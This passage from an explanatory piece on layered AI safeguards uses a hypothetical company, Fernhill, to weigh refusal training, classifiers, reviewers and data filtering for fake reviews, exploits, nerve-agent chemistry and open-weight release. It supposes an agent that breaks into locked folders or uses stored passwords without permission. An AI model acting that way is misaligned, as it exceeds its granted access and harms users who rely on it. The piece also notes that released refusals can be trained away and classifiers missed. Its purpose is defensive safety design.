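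The fake reviews call for account monitoring. Training the model to refuse hotel reviews would annoy honest guests and still wouldn't give it a count of the reviews the account had requested. A slow response is acceptable here, so a person can look at the account before Fernhill restricts it.

Leaving exploit requests to the service is Fernhill's least comfortable choice. Exploits can cause severe harm, which is a reason to train the model to refuse them as well. But Fernhill expects to change its rules often, and if it trained in refusals, approved security professionals would need a model without them. It therefore blocks exploit requests with a classifier by default and lifts the block for customers whose identity and work it has checked. If the classifier misses a request, the model has no training to refuse it. Fernhill accepts this risk only because, in its tests, the model's exploits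 are no better than those from freely available tools. If a later model does better, Fernhill will train it to refuse the most dangerous requests.

Fernhill needs to train the agent on the borrowed-password problem first, because its staff use the agent before most of the public safeguards are in place. The company trains the agent to stop and ask when it lacks permission, and adds a reviewer that checks certain commands before they run. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and meets a locked folder in 100 of them. If it breaks into 0.3% of those folders, Fernhill can expect an incident about every three days. A reviewer that stops 90% of those attempts would reduce that to about one a month. Fernhill considers that too many, so it also requires the user's approval before the agent can use any stored password.

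### If Fernhill releases the weights

If Fernhill wants to let anyone download the same model, it has to reconsider every assignment that uses one of its layers, because it would lose control of them. The outcome differs for the nerve agent and the exploits.

The safeguard against nerve agent requests moves from "both" to the weights alone, and refusal training is no longer enough, because anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. Fernhill's best option is to train a new model from scratch with the relevant chemistry removed from the pretraining data, since the current model already contains that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on biology, so Fernhill can't assume that it will give the same result for chemistry. Fernhill would have to test whether the new model can still give substantial help after further training on the dangerous chemistry, or with relevant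 documents in the prompt. If it can, Fernhill should keep the model hosted.

Fernhill can't leave exploits to a layer of the service once the weights are public, so it has to consider them when deciding whether to release the model at all. Filtering the training data would work poorly, because writing an exploit draws on much of the programming knowledge that makes the model useful. Training the model to refuse would hinder defenders who run it as released, and attackers could remove the refusals. Fernhill might still publish the weights if the model adds little to what attackers can already do, and give defenders access a few months earlier so that they can fix the vulnerabilities it finds. But it can't reverse the release if it has misjudged how much the model helps attackers.
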